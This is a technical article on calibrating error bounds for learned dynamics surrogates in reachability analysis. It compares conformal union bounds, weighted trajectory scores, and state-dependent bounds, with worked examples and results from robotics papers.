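The one-dimensional example, with initial states uniform on $[0, 1]$, shows the drawback of that alternative. After one step, the surrogate's set is $[0.9, 1.4]$ and the plant's states fill $[1.05, 1.55]$. The residual is always 0.15, so residual calibration gives $[0.75, 1.55]$. The distance by which the plant's state lies outside $[0.9, 1.4]$ is at most 0.125 in 95% of cases, so calibrating on that distance with plenty of data gives about $[0.775, 1.525]$. This set is smaller and still has 95% coverage, but it excludes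 every trajectory that starts above 0.95. These trajectories end at the edge of the reachable set, which is often the part closest to an obstacle. Residual calibration leaves out no trajectory here, because the surrogate's error is the same for all initial states.

The surrogate is most useful when the initial state is known. On a real run, the controller can often measure $x_0$, and the proof of Hashemi and colleagues shows that the narrower tube $F(x_0) \oplus E$ has the stated coverage. In the example, a start at 0.4 gives $[0.95, 1.25]$ after one step, which is 0.3 wide instead of 0.8. If the measurement is slightly uncertain, set propagation can start from a small box around it. A Christoffel set fitted to all the end states together can't be narrowed this way without new data. But the tube's coverage is still an average over random starts, so it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for repeated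 runs from 0.4.

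## Calibrating each step or the whole trajectory

The 2023 conformal flowpipe method sets a separate threshold for each number the surrogate predicts and divides the allowed failure probability among them. With hundreds of predicted numbers, this takes thousands of calibration trajectories and can make the error box much wider than necessary. Alternatives are to give each trajectory a single score, or to calibrate one-step errors and let the recursion accumulate them.

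### What the methods rank

Let $e_{k,j}$ be the rollout error in coordinate $j$ at step $k$. A trajectory with $n$ coordinates and $K$ steps has $nK$ such errors.

With component thresholds, each of the $nK$ errors exceeds its threshold with probability at most $\alpha/(nK)$, so by the union bound, the probability that any error exceeds its threshold is at most $\alpha$.

With a trajectory score, each trajectory is reduced to its largest weighted error:

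$$s = \max_{k,j}\; w_{k,j}\,|e_{k,j}|.$$

Conformal prediction then gives one threshold $q$ with failure probability $\alpha$. If $s \le q$, every error satisfies $|e_{k,j}| \le q/w_{k,j}$, so the error box has half-width $q/w_{k,j}$ in component $j$ at step $k$. We don't have to divide $\alpha$ among the components, because the maximum in $s$ covers all of them.

One-step thresholds apply to the error in predicting the next state from the true current state. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) prove in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* that if each of $K$ steps gets a failure probability of $\alpha/K$, all one-step errors along a new trajectory are within their thresholds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When they are, inflating the reachable set by the threshold at each step of the recursion keeps the trajectory in the flowpipe. Calibrating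 on a single score per trajectory, its largest weighted one-step error, would also work.

All of these methods rank errors or scores from different trajectories, so only the trajectories need to be exchangeable, as Weisman, Shlezinger and Laufer-Goldshtein (2026) point out in *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions*. For a component threshold, the ranked errors all come from the same step and coordinate, one from each trajectory.

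Successive states of one trajectory are generally not exchangeable, so pooling the errors from all steps can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose that in every trajectory, a robot's one-step error is below 0.02 for 19 steps and above it at the 20th, when the robot touches the ground. The last step supplies only 5% of the pooled errors, so a threshold set to cover 90% of the pool is below 0.02, and the error at landing always exceeds it.

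### The arithmetic of the union bound

For six coordinates, 50 steps and 95% coverage overall, each of the 300 components may fail with probability

$$\frac{0.05}{300} \approx 0.000167,$$

so each threshold needs a coverage of 99.983%. A finite conformal threshold with failure probability $a$ exists only if $(m+1)\,a \ge 1$, where $m$ is the number of calibration trajectories. Here that means at least $300/0.05 - 1 = 5{,}999$ trajectories. A trajectory score needs only $1/0.05 - 1 = 19$.

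Nineteen calibration trajectories is the minimum, and about 14% of calibration sets of that size give coverage below 90%. Comparing the two methods on the same number of trajectories is more useful. With 5,999 trajectories, the union bound has to use the largest error in every component, while the trajectory score can leave out the 299 trajectories with the highest scores.

If the errors are independent, the union bound is almost exact. Covering 300 independent errors jointly with probability 0.95 requires covering each with probability $0.95^{1/300}$, or 99.983%. The union bound becomes overly conservative when errors occur together, because it counts a trajectory that fails at ten steps as ten failures.

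Lindemann and colleagues' experiments suggest that failures at different steps often occur in the same trajectory. Their planner steers a robot among pedestrians whose positions a recurrent neural network predicts, and it adds the conformal threshold to the distance it keeps from each predicted position. The predictions are for the pedestrians instead of the robot, but the calibration works the same way. With 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 steps and a 95% target, the threshold at each step is the fifth-largest error, which a new error exceeds with probability of about 0.25%. If failures at different steps never coincided, about 5% of trajectories would leave their regions. In the test, 2 of 500 trajectories (0.4%) did. A pedestrian who turns unexpectedly is probably mispredicted for several steps in a row.

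The union bound also limited their second experiment, in the driving simulator CARLA. The car drove for 60 planning steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided the failure probability by 30, citing a shortage of calibration data. Their 1,500 calibration trajectories exceeded the 1,199 needed for finite thresholds over 60 steps, but each threshold would have been the largest error in the calibration set. Dividing by 30 guarantees 95% coverage over 30 steps but only 90% over the full drive. For each look-ahead time, they also used the smallest threshold found across starting times, which weakens the guarantee further. The car violated the safety constraint in only one of 100 test runs, but this good result does not test the theorem as stated.

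### Long tails make the difference large

The union bound wastes more width the further the tail of the error distribution extends. If all 300 errors rise and fall together, a trajectory score needs to cover only the 95% quantile of each, while the union bound uses the 99.983% quantile. The ratio of these quantiles is therefore the largest saving one can expect when the weights match each error's scale.

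| Size of the error | 95% quantile | 99.983% quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Absolute value of a standard normal variable | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t \ge 1$ | 4.5 | 77.5 | 17 |

For bounded errors that are spread evenly, the choice hardly matters. For the long-tailed distribution in the last row, the union bound makes the box 17 times wider in every component. The extreme quantile is also hard to estimate. With 5,999 trajectories it is the single largest observation, which changes a lot from one sample to the next when the distribution is long-tailed.

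### Choosing weights by optimisation

A trajectory score with equal weights produces a box of the same width at every step. Prediction errors usually grow over the horizon, so the last steps determine the threshold and the boxes at early steps are much wider than necessary. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) chooses the weights from data. It measures the error at step $k$ by its Euclidean length $r_k$, so each step has one weight $w_k$ and its prediction region is a ball of radius $q/w_k$.

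Their method looks for the weights that minimise the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the scores in a first calibration set, subject to $w_k \ge 0$ and $w_1 + \dots + w_K = 1$. Without the condition on the sum, setting every weight to zero would make all the scores zero and the regions infinite.

For example, suppose the error is always 0.1 at the first step and 0.4 at the second. With equal weights of 0.5, the score is 0.2 and both regions have radius 0.4. The best weights, 0.8 and 0.2, make both weighted errors 0.08 and give radii of 0.1 and 0.4.

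This optimisation contains a maximum and a quantile, neither of which is linear. Cleaveland and colleagues replace them as follows:

1. The score of each trajectory becomes a variable that must be at least as large as each of its weighted errors. An exact description of the maximum would also need an upper limit and binary variables, but they prove that dropping these does not change the best achievable quantile.
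2. The quantile is itself the solution of a small linear program. They replace that program by its optimality conditions, some of which require the product of two nonnegative variables to be zero.

Conditions of that last type make the problem a linear complementarity program, which existing solvers can handle. Solving it for 50 trajectories of 20 steps took 0.21 seconds on average, compared with 0.53 seconds for the version with binary variables.

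Steps with small radii dominate the objective. Because the weights sum to 1, the threshold $q$ equals $1/\sum_k (1/\rho_k)$, where $\rho_k$ is the radius at step $k$, so minimising $q$ is the same as minimising the harmonic mean of the radii. In the two-step example, radii of 0.10 and 0.40 give the same $q$ as radii of 0.09 and 0.72. An engineer who needs a narrow flowpipe near an obstacle at a late step might prefer another objective. Any objective gives valid coverage if the threshold comes from separate data.

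Those separate data are necessary because the optimisation chooses weights that make the scores small on its own data, and it can do this by ignoring the trajectories that are hardest to cover. A new trajectory was not used to choose the weights, so its score will tend to be larger, and the old and new scores are not exchangeable. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fix the weights using one set of trajectories and compute the threshold from another. The first set can be small because poor weights make the regions wider but do not invalidate them.

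### Pedestrians and a fighter jet

Cleaveland and colleagues compared their regions with the union bound at a 95% target, repeating each experiment with 100 random divisions of the data. In the pedestrian experiment, a network predicted 20 positions over 2.5 seconds. They used 50 trajectories for the weights, 596 for the threshold and 645 for testing. In the other experiment, a network predicted a simulated F16's altitude at 25 steps while the aircraft avoided the ground. They used 100 to 400 of the 1,000 calibration trajectories for the weights and tested on 900 others.

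| Experiment | Steps | Coverage with a trajectory score | Coverage with the union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F16 altitude | 25 | 95.3% | 99.3% |

The trajectory score comes close to the requested coverage in both cases, while the union bound misses less than a fifth as many trajectories as that coverage allows. The trajectory score also gives smaller regions than the union bound, and the relative improvement is greater for pedestrians. Cleaveland and colleagues attribute this to the longer tails of the pedestrian errors. Their plots support the explanation, since the gap between the 95% quantile and the stricter one is much larger for pedestrians.

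In the pedestrian experiment, the union bound requires 99.75% coverage at each step. With 646 or fewer calibration trajectories, the threshold at each step is therefore the largest error at that step, so one unusual pedestrian can determine the width used for everyone.

Using more trajectories to set the weights made the F16 regions slightly smaller, but it left fewer for the threshold, which made the coverage less stable. The standard deviation of the coverage rose from 0.77 percentage points with 100 trajectories for the weights to 0.95 with 400. The average coverage was the same, so 100 trajectories seem to be enough for 25 weights.

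### Thousands of components

Trajectory scores make reachability analysis practical for high-dimensional systems. In *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2026) train a Koopman model, in which one network maps the state to a longer vector of features with approximately linear dynamics and a second network maps the features back to the state. The verifier has to bound only these two networks, because the steps between them are linear.

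Their weights require no optimisation. Each weight is the reciprocal of the largest error for one coordinate at one step in a separate set of trajectories, with a small constant added to the error to prevent division by zero. The threshold then works as a common scale factor, so a threshold of 1.2 gives an error box 1.2 times as wide as the box of largest errors in that set.

| System | Coordinates × steps | Target | Calibration trajectories | Fewest for a union bound | Observed coverage |
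|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 × 100 | 99% | 100 | 29,999 | 100% |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 × 100 | 99% | 100 | 59,999 | 100% |
| Quadcopter | 12 × 200 | 99% | 100 | 239,999 | 100% |
| Hopping robot | 11 × 225 | 99% | 100 | 247,499 | 100% |
| Swimming robot | 28 × 400 | 95% | 100 | 223,999 | 99.5% |

The fifth column applies the union bound to every component. At 99%, the threshold is the largest of the 100 scores, and about one calibration set in 20 would give an error box with true coverage below 97%. The observed figures are higher partly because a trajectory's error can fall outside the error box while the trajectory stays inside the flowpipe, which contains predictions from the whole initial set. Nath and colleagues present this stability as an advantage over calibrating errors without reachable sets. It is useful in practice, but the theorem guarantees only the target coverage.

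They calibrate their thresholds on reference paths drawn at random from a planner, so the same error box applies to any new reference path from that planner. Compared with calibration for a single reference path, this makes a typical side of the flowpipe larger by a factor of 1.3 for the hopping robot, 1.4 for the swimming robot and about 15 for the planar quadcopter, judging by the reported average log-volumes and assuming natural logarithms. A planner that produces a different mix of reference paths would need a new calibration.

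### Rotating the error box

The error boxes so far have sides parallel to the coordinate axes and are centred on zero. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) removes both restrictions. The method computes the average and covariance of the surrogate's errors on the training data. It then subtracts the average from the errors and rotates them to the principal axes, the directions in which they vary most and least. The score is the largest component of the rotated error, after dividing each component by its largest value in training. Fresh trajectories then provide the threshold.

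Centring the box on the average error corrects constant errors without widening the reachable set. In the one-dimensional example used throughout, the surrogate's next state is always 0.15 too low, and its reachable set after one step is $[0.9, 1.4]$. A box centred on zero expands this set to $[0.75, 1.55]$, while a box centred on the average error has zero width and shifts the set to $[1.05, 1.55]$, which is exactly the plant's reachable set.

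Rotating the box helps when errors in different coordinates are correlated. Suppose the errors in two coordinates fill a thin rectangle along the diagonal, 2 units long and 0.2 wide. The smallest axis-aligned box has an area of about 2.4, while the rotated box has an area of 0.4. However, the rotated box can extend slightly further along a single coordinate. If the errors fill an ellipse of the same length and width, the half-width in each coordinate is 0.78 for the rotated box and 0.71 for the axis-aligned one. The axis-aligned box may therefore be better for a safety condition that involves only one coordinate, such as altitude.

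Hashemi and colleagues also replace the single long surrogate with many small networks, each predicting one part of the trajectory directly from the initial state. Small networks can be trained in parallel and are easier to verify exactly. For a hovering quadcopter with 12 coordinates and 100 steps, they used 20,000 calibration trajectories and a target of 99.99%. A trajectory score needs at least 9,999 trajectories for this target, but a union bound over the 1,200 components would need about 12 million. They also computed a 4,000-step flowpipe for a car powertrain with 27 coordinates, using 10,000 calibration trajectories and a 95% target that included an allowance for stronger noise.

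For the hovering quadcopter, the new flowpipe is visibly tighter than the one from the group's previous method. The gain comes from the rotated box and the smaller surrogates together, and the comparison does not show how much each contributes. Avoiding the union bound does not explain the gain, because the previous method already used a weighted maximum.

### When the union bound does as well

Trajectory scores do not always lead to stronger safety claims. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a one-step surrogate and a controller together, then roll the surrogate out and calibrate its errors both with a union bound over the steps and with Cleaveland and colleagues' trajectory score. They allow a failure probability of 0.1 and have 1,000 calibration trajectories, 100 of which they use to set the trajectory score's weights.

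To verify a controller, they draw 2,000 new initial states and count how many have a tube that avoids the unsafe set. On the cart-pole balancing task, their controller keeps a high verified safety probability for at least 50 steps, while no other controller they tested has a useful guarantee beyond 20. The two calibration methods give almost the same verified safety in most of their environments, though the union bound does better on one planar quadrotor task.

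Ma and colleagues explain that the best weights are nearly equal because their trained systems have similar error bounds at all steps, and they treat nearly equal weights as equivalent to the union bound. Equal weights alone do not make the two methods equivalent, since the trajectory score still uses the 90% quantile of the maximum while the union bound uses a stricter quantile at each step. Short tails or nearly independent errors would explain the agreement better. The two tubes may also differ in width without affecting the measure of success, because an initial state counts as safe whenever its tube avoids the unsafe set.

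Their theorem also assumes that the conformal guarantee holds for every fixed initial state, but conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over initial states. If a share $p$ of initial states pass the check, the theorem gives a bound of $p(1-\alpha)$. With average coverage, all the failures might occur among the states that passed, so the bound should be $p - \alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, this lowers the bound only from 0.873 to 0.87 when $p = 0.97$, but from 0.45 to 0.40 when $p = 0.5$.

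### Predicting again as states are observed

A flowpipe computed before the run has to allow for everything that might happen by the last step. During the run, a controller can instead measure the state and start a new prediction from it. *Multi-step reachability with asymmetric conformal prediction for safety-critical autonomous systems* (Chaabra, 2025) builds tubes this way, rolling the surrogate forward from the current state over a limited horizon, with error thresholds that depend on how many steps ahead it predicts.

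In the one-dimensional example, suppose the plant starts at 1. Before the run, the surrogate predicts 1.75 for step four, and the rollout error of 0.281 gives the interval $[1.469, 2.031]$. Starting from the measured value of 1.963 at step three, the surrogate predicts 1.881 for step four with an error of at most 0.15, which gives $[1.731, 2.031]$. The new interval is about half as wide, but it is available only one step before the plant enters the unsafe region.

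Chaabra also calibrates the upper and lower errors separately. If a surrogate's predictions are never too high and at most 0.3 too low, a symmetric interval has to extend 0.3 in both directions, while an asymmetric one can extend only upwards. Splitting the failure probability equally between the two sides raises the minimum number of calibration trajectories for 95% coverage from 19 to 39.

When a run uses 50 successive tubes, each with 95% coverage, the probability that at least one fails could be much higher than 5%. A guarantee for the whole run must cover all the tubes jointly, using either a union bound or a score equal to the largest error across all tubes in a trajectory. Pooling errors from different starting times would again mix states that are not exchangeable.

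Lindemann and colleagues avoid most of this problem because their planner executes only one step before predicting again. Safety therefore depends on the one-step predictions being correct, provided the planner finds a feasible plan every time. In their first pedestrian experiment, the average cost was 367 with replanning and 414 when following the initial plan.

### Rollout errors or one-step errors

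A verifier that computes the whole flowpipe in advance has to propagate one-step errors through the recursion. In the earlier example, $L = 1$ and each one-step error is independently $+0.02$ or $-0.02$ with equal probability. The table shows the half-width of the error term for 95% coverage over 20 steps in this example, assuming enough data to know the error distribution exactly.

| Step | One-step bound in the recursion | Rollout errors, union bound | Rollout errors, trajectory score with equal weights |
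|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

The recursion must allow for all the errors having the same sign, whereas measured rollout errors already include any cancellation between errors of opposite sign. At step 20, the trajectory score halves the width, but this reduction disappears if the surrogate's errors always have the same sign. At step five, the trajectory score is the worst of the three, a problem that Cleaveland and colleagues' weights address.

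Rollout thresholds hold for only one controller, one distribution of initial states and one horizon. If a new controller raises $L$ from 0.9 to 1.1, for example, the old threshold for step 20 could be too small by a factor of six.

A one-step bound can be reused across controllers and horizons only if it holds wherever those controllers take the system. A certified bound or a valid Lipschitz bound holds throughout its region. A conformal one-step threshold usually doesn't, because it is also calibrated on trajectories recorded under one controller. Conformal calibration of one-step errors therefore usually gives the wider sets that result from recursion without making the bound reusable.

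Once the controller is fixed, a weighted trajectory score on rollout errors is usually the best choice. It needs few trajectories, so recalibrating for a new controller is often practical. The union bound is a reasonable alternative if there are few components, the errors have short tails and data are plentiful, since it adapts to each step without needing weights. While the controller is still changing, an engineer can use a one-step bound to guide the design, then calibrate the final version on fresh rollouts.

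## One error bound everywhere or a bound that depends on the state

A single error bound $\varepsilon$ enlarges every reachable set by the same amount, even though the model's error may be that large only in a small part of the region, usually where training data were scarce. A bound that depends on the state can be smaller elsewhere, but the error added at each step then depends on the size of the reachable set, which can make the flowpipe grow without limit.

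### The largest error over the enclosure

The bound so far has been uniform, one number $\varepsilon$ for all of $D$. A state-dependent bound is a function $\varepsilon(x)$ with

$$\|f_\pi(x) - g_\pi(x)\| \le \varepsilon(x) \quad\text{for every } x \in D.$$

The verifier doesn't know where in the enclosure the plant is, so it has to allow for the largest error anywhere in the enclosure:

$$\varepsilon_k = \max_{x \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}_k} \varepsilon(x), \qquad \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1} \supseteq g_\pi(\hat{\mathcal{R}}_k) \oplus [-\varepsilon_k, \varepsilon_k]^n.$$

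This keeps the true state inside the computed reachable sets. If $x_k \in \hat{\mathcal{R}}_k \subseteq D$, then $\|f_\pi(x_k) - g_\pi(x_k)\| \le \varepsilon(x_k) \le \varepsilon_k$. Hence $x_{k+1} \in g_\pi(\hat{\mathcal{R}}_k) \oplus [-\varepsilon_k, \varepsilon_k]^n \subseteq \hat{\mathcal{R}}_{k+1}$.

For example, suppose the surrogate's closed loop maps $x$ to $0.9x$, $D$ is the interval $|x| \le 1$, and $\varepsilon(x) = 0.01 + 0.05|x|$. If the system starts at exactly 0, the enclosures are intervals $[-r_k, r_k]$. The uniform bound is 0.06, the value of $\varepsilon$ at the edge of $D$, so $r_{k+1} = 0.9\,r_k + 0.06$, which approaches 0.6. The state-dependent bound uses the largest value of $\varepsilon$ on the current enclosure, $0.01 + 0.05\,r_k$, so $r_{k+1} = 0.95\,r_k + 0.01$, which approaches 0.2.

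Using the error bound's value at the centre of the enclosure gives an incorrect limit of 0.1. The plant $0.9x + 0.01 + 0.05|x|$ satisfies the bound everywhere, but it reaches 0.0195 on the second step, beyond the upper end of the interval computed from the centre, which is 0.019.

Uniform bounds can also give a limit close to 0.2 if the region is shrunk repeatedly. On $|x| \le 0.6$ the largest error is 0.04, which gives a limit of 0.4, and repeating the argument gives 0.3, then 0.25, and so on. This works because the system stays near one point. A robot that crosses both regions where the model is accurate and regions where it is not in one run doesn't stay near one point, so it benefits more from a bound that varies with the state.

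### When a wider tube meets larger errors

If the slope of the bound rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the uniform bound becomes 0.16 and the state-dependent recursion becomes $r_{k+1} = 1.05\,r_k + 0.01$. The table gives the radius $r_k$ in both cases.

| Step | Slope 0.05, uniform | Slope 0.05, state-dependent | Slope 0.15, uniform | Slope 0.15, state-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
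| 10 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 1.04 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.13 | no guarantee | 0.33 |
| 37 | 0.59 | 0.17 | no guarantee | 1.02 |
| Limit | 0.6 | 0.2 | none | none |

With the steeper slope, the uniform enclosure leaves $D$ at step 10 and the state-dependent one at step 37, so neither gives a guarantee for all time. A wider tube contains states with larger errors, which widen the tube further. The plant $0.9x + 0.01 + 0.15|x|$ satisfies the bound and, starting from 0, follows the upper edge of the tube exactly, so the growth is not an artefact of the analysis.

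In general, suppose $\varepsilon(x)$ rises by at most $s$ per unit of distance. A tube of radius $r_k$ around the surrogate's trajectory $\hat x_k$ then needs

$$r_{k+1} = (L + s)\,r_k + \varepsilon(\hat x_k).$$

The slope adds to the Lipschitz constant, so the tube levels off only if $L + s < 1$. For a closed loop with $L = 0.9$, the error must therefore grow by less than 0.1 per unit of distance. The formula can use the value at the centre because the term $s\,r_k$ covers the rest of the tube.

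The same issue arises in model predictive control (MPC), where a controller repeatedly optimises a plan and carries out its first input. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues, 2019) includes the tube's radius as a variable in the optimisation, which leads the controller to avoid highly uncertain areas. It bounds the disturbance over a whole neighbourhood of the planned state. A smaller neighbourhood inside a larger one must never get a larger bound, so that the bounds stay valid when the controller replans. The tube in *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) is a fixed polytope multiplied by a scale that changes over time, and the method needs an explicit assumption to keep that scale bounded.

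A constant tube can rule out a robot's best route. In a comparison in *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022), the constant tube was too wide to fit between the obstacles, so the planned path went around them. The plan with the state-dependent tube went through the gap. The comparison used half the original parametric uncertainty for both tubes, because the planner could not find a path with the constant tube at the original level.

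### From a Lipschitz bound to a tracking tube

Chou, Ozay and Berenson build a motion planner on a state-dependent bound in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*. For a pair $z$ of state and input, and training pairs $z_i$ with measured errors $e_i$, their bound is

$$\varepsilon(z) = \min_i \big( e_i + L_{\text{err}} \|z - z_i\| \big),$$

with errors and distances in Euclidean length. It is small near well-fitted data and grows away from them, by at most $L_{\text{err}}$ per unit. The uniform bound in *Planning with Learned Dynamics* combines the largest training error with the largest gap, even if the two occur in different places. Suppose $L_{\text{err}} = 0.1$, the largest training error is 0.15 and the largest gap is 0.5. The uniform bound is 0.20. At a point 0.2 away from a sample with an error of 0.01, the state-dependent bound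 is at most 0.03.

The earlier planner's one-step correction doesn't work for cars and drones, which have fewer inputs than state coordinates. Their controllers can only shrink a deviation gradually, and only in a suitable measure of distance. A contraction metric provides such a measure by assigning a positive definite matrix $M(x)$ to each state $x$ and giving a small displacement $v$ from $x$ the length $\sqrt{v^\top M(x)\,v}$. The distance between two states is the length of the shortest path between them. If $M$ is constant and diagonal, the metric simply rescales each coordinate, like the rescaling that earlier made a stable system contract.

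Let $\rho$ be the distance from the planned state to the actual one in this metric. Without model error, the controller shrinks $\rho$ at a rate of at least $\lambda$. Let $\overline{m}$ and $\underline{m}$ be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $M(x)$ over the region. A model error of size $d$ then changes the inequality to

$$\dot\rho \le -\lambda\rho + \sqrt{\overline{m}}\; d.$$

The error $d$ depends on the actual state and input. The state is at most $\rho/\sqrt{\underline{m}}$ from the plan, and the controller's correction changes the input by at most $\delta_u$ times that distance. If $z^*$ is the planned pair, $d$ is at most $\varepsilon(z^*) + L_{\text{err}}(1 + \delta_u)\,\rho/\sqrt{\underline{m}}$, so

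$$\dot\rho \le -\Big(\lambda - L_{\text{err}}(1+\delta_u)\sqrt{\overline{m}/\underline{m}}\Big)\rho + \sqrt{\overline{m}}\;\varepsilon(z^*).$$

Solving this along the plan gives the tube, whose Euclidean radius is at most $\rho/\sqrt{\underline{m}}$. Chou and colleagues call the expression in the large brackets the effective contraction rate. It has the same role as $1 - L - s$ in discrete time. A stronger controller can raise $\lambda$, but it also makes larger corrections, which may move the inputs away from the training data.

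For a simulated quadrotor, the published constants give an effective rate of $0.09 - 0.15 = -0.06$, so the bound on the tube grows over time and is useful only for short plans. With a uniform error bound, the rate would stay at 0.09 and the tube would level off, but at a radius about 81 times the error bound.

Chou and colleagues train the surrogate first, penalizing both its error and how fast the error changes between training points. They then train the metric, and a controller if necessary, to raise the effective rate. Training everything at once tended to produce a valid metric for a very inaccurate model. The tube is only as reliable as the extreme-value fits that estimate $L_{\text{err}}$ and the other constants.

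### Planning through accurate regions

The planner grows a tree of possible motions from the start. It picks a branch, applies a random input to the surrogate for a short time and computes the tube along the new piece. It rejects the piece if the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted region around the training data. Tubes are narrower where the surrogate is more accurate, so the planner rejects fewer extensions of branches there. The tree therefore tends to grow towards those regions without an explicit reward.

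Chou and colleagues compared this planner with two that stayed in the same trusted region but used a uniform error bound, either the mean or the largest training error. The table shows the number of simulated tasks in which the system left its tube or the planner found no plan.

| System | State coordinates | Tasks | State-dependent bound | Mean training error | Largest training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
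| Car | 4 | 50 | 0 | 6 left the tube | 19 without a plan |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 65 | 0 | 14 left the tube | 65 without a plan |
| Rope pulled by one end | 22 | 10 | 0 | 10 left the tube | 6 left the tube |

The largest training error, used as a uniform bound, was too conservative for the quadrotor and not conservative enough for the rope. One badly fitted training point raises the bound everywhere, but the bound doesn't account for any larger errors between training points. A valid uniform bound would have to cover those errors too, which would make planning even harder, so the table probably understates the advantage of the state-dependent bound. The paper plots the tubes but doesn't list their radii, so the number of feasible plans is the clearest measure of how much narrower the state-dependent tubes are.

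On the car, the average tracking error was 0.008 with the state-dependent bound and 0.020 when the largest training error was used as the bound everywhere. Part of this improvement comes from planning through places where the surrogate is more accurate. But the state-dependent bound relies on an estimate of $L_{\text{err}}$ that applies only in the trusted region. When the planner could leave that region, the car left its tube in 43 of 50 tasks and the quadrotor in all 65.

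### Learning the bound itself

For noisy data, *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning* replaces the Lipschitz bound with a second network $w(x, u)$, trained to be at least as large as the observed errors. An extreme-value fit then estimates $\varphi$, the largest amount by which the error still exceeds $w(x, u)$, and the bound is $w(x, u) + \varphi$. Since $\varphi$ is one number for the whole region, a single place where $w$ is far too small raises the bound everywhere.

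The propagation rule needs the maximum of $w$ over the tube. This is hard to compute for a large network, so the method instead uses the value of $w$ on the plan plus a Lipschitz constant times the tube's radius. For a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, the published constants give an effective contraction rate of about $0.33 - 0.08 = 0.25$, so the tube's radius levels off if the error along the plan stays bounded.

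The Jackal drove on a mostly cement floor with a patch of artificial rough terrain. The surrogate's training data excluded the patch, but the data for $w$ included it, so the error bound was large there. The planner found no paths across the patch. In 24 runs of eight plans, the robot never hit an obstacle. With a planner that checked only the planned path for collisions, not the tube, 40% of runs hit a barrel.

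### A separate bound for each cell

If the plant's reference equations are known, the cell-by-cell check described earlier can certify a different error bound in each cell, because the proof for one cell doesn't depend on the target bound in another. The verifier then uses the largest bound among the cells that the enclosure touches.

A few cells can be enough to get a radius close to the one from the continuous function. In the example with slope 0.05, cells of width 0.25 have bounds of 0.0225, 0.035, 0.0475 and 0.06 on each side of zero. A tube that starts at 0 uses the bound 0.0225 and approaches a radius of 0.225, so it never leaves the two innermost cells. The continuous function gives a radius of 0.2, and the uniform bound gives 0.6. A wider tube doesn't raise the error bound while it stays within a cell, but if it crosses into a cell with a larger bound, the error bound jumps to that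 cell's full value.

The verifier can also split an enclosure that overlaps several cells and propagate each piece with its own bound. The same inclusion proof applies to each piece. Splitting gives tighter sets, but the number of pieces can multiply at every step.

### Conformal thresholds for regions

Conformal prediction can, without equations, provide a separate error bound for each region. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) does this for errors in perception instead of dynamics. The test system is again the mountain car. Its equations of motion are known, but a neural network estimates its position from an image. Blur makes the estimate much worse at some positions than at others. Because the controller acts on the estimate, the verifier adds the error bound to the estimated position rather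 than to the car's next state.

The method divides the state space into $M$ regions and calibrates each one as follows:

1. For each calibration trajectory that enters the region, record the largest perception error while the car is there.
2. Take the conformal threshold of these scores for a failure probability of $\alpha/M$.
3. During verification, widen the position estimate by the threshold of the region that contains the state.

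By the union bound over the regions, the probability that a run exceeds any of the thresholds is at most $\alpha$. As with a trajectory score, this bound doesn't depend on the number of time steps. With seven regions and $\alpha = 0.05$, at least 139 trajectories must pass through each region for its threshold to be finite. A union bound over the experiment's 90 steps would require 1,799 trajectories.

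Waite and colleagues use 500 trajectories to place the boundaries and 1,500 others for calibration. A genetic algorithm searches for boundaries that keep the thresholds small, giving more weight to regions that the car visits often. It also gives more weight to early steps, multiplying the error at step $t$ by $0.9^t$, because early errors accumulate in the flowpipe. With seven regions, weighting the early steps more heavily reduced the largest width from 0.145 to 0.115.

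| Regions | Largest width, equal regions | Largest width, optimised regions | Average computing time, optimised regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 | 2,729 s |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

A single region gave a width of 0.939, more than half the length of the track. Going from three to five equal regions made the result worse, so the position of the boundaries can matter more than their number. The main competing method was Cleaveland and colleagues' weighted trajectory score, which has a separate bound at each time step. It gave a width of 0.225 in 1,044 seconds.

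The advantage of using seven regions shrinks when the competing method is better tuned. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) used more trajectories to choose the competing method's weights, which reduced its largest width to 0.177. The seven regions still gave 0.115, but the total computation took 256 hours instead of 48 because the method has to split enclosures that overlap several regions.

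On a simulated racing car that steers using a laser range-finder, the smallest total area of the reachable sets was nearly the same with regions (2.456 square metres) as with time-based bounds (2.469). Most of the perception error occurs near one corner. The cars start in the same small area with the same throttle, so they probably reach the corner at about the same time, and time then predicts the error almost as well as position does. The proven distance from the wall improved from 20 to 21 centimetres.

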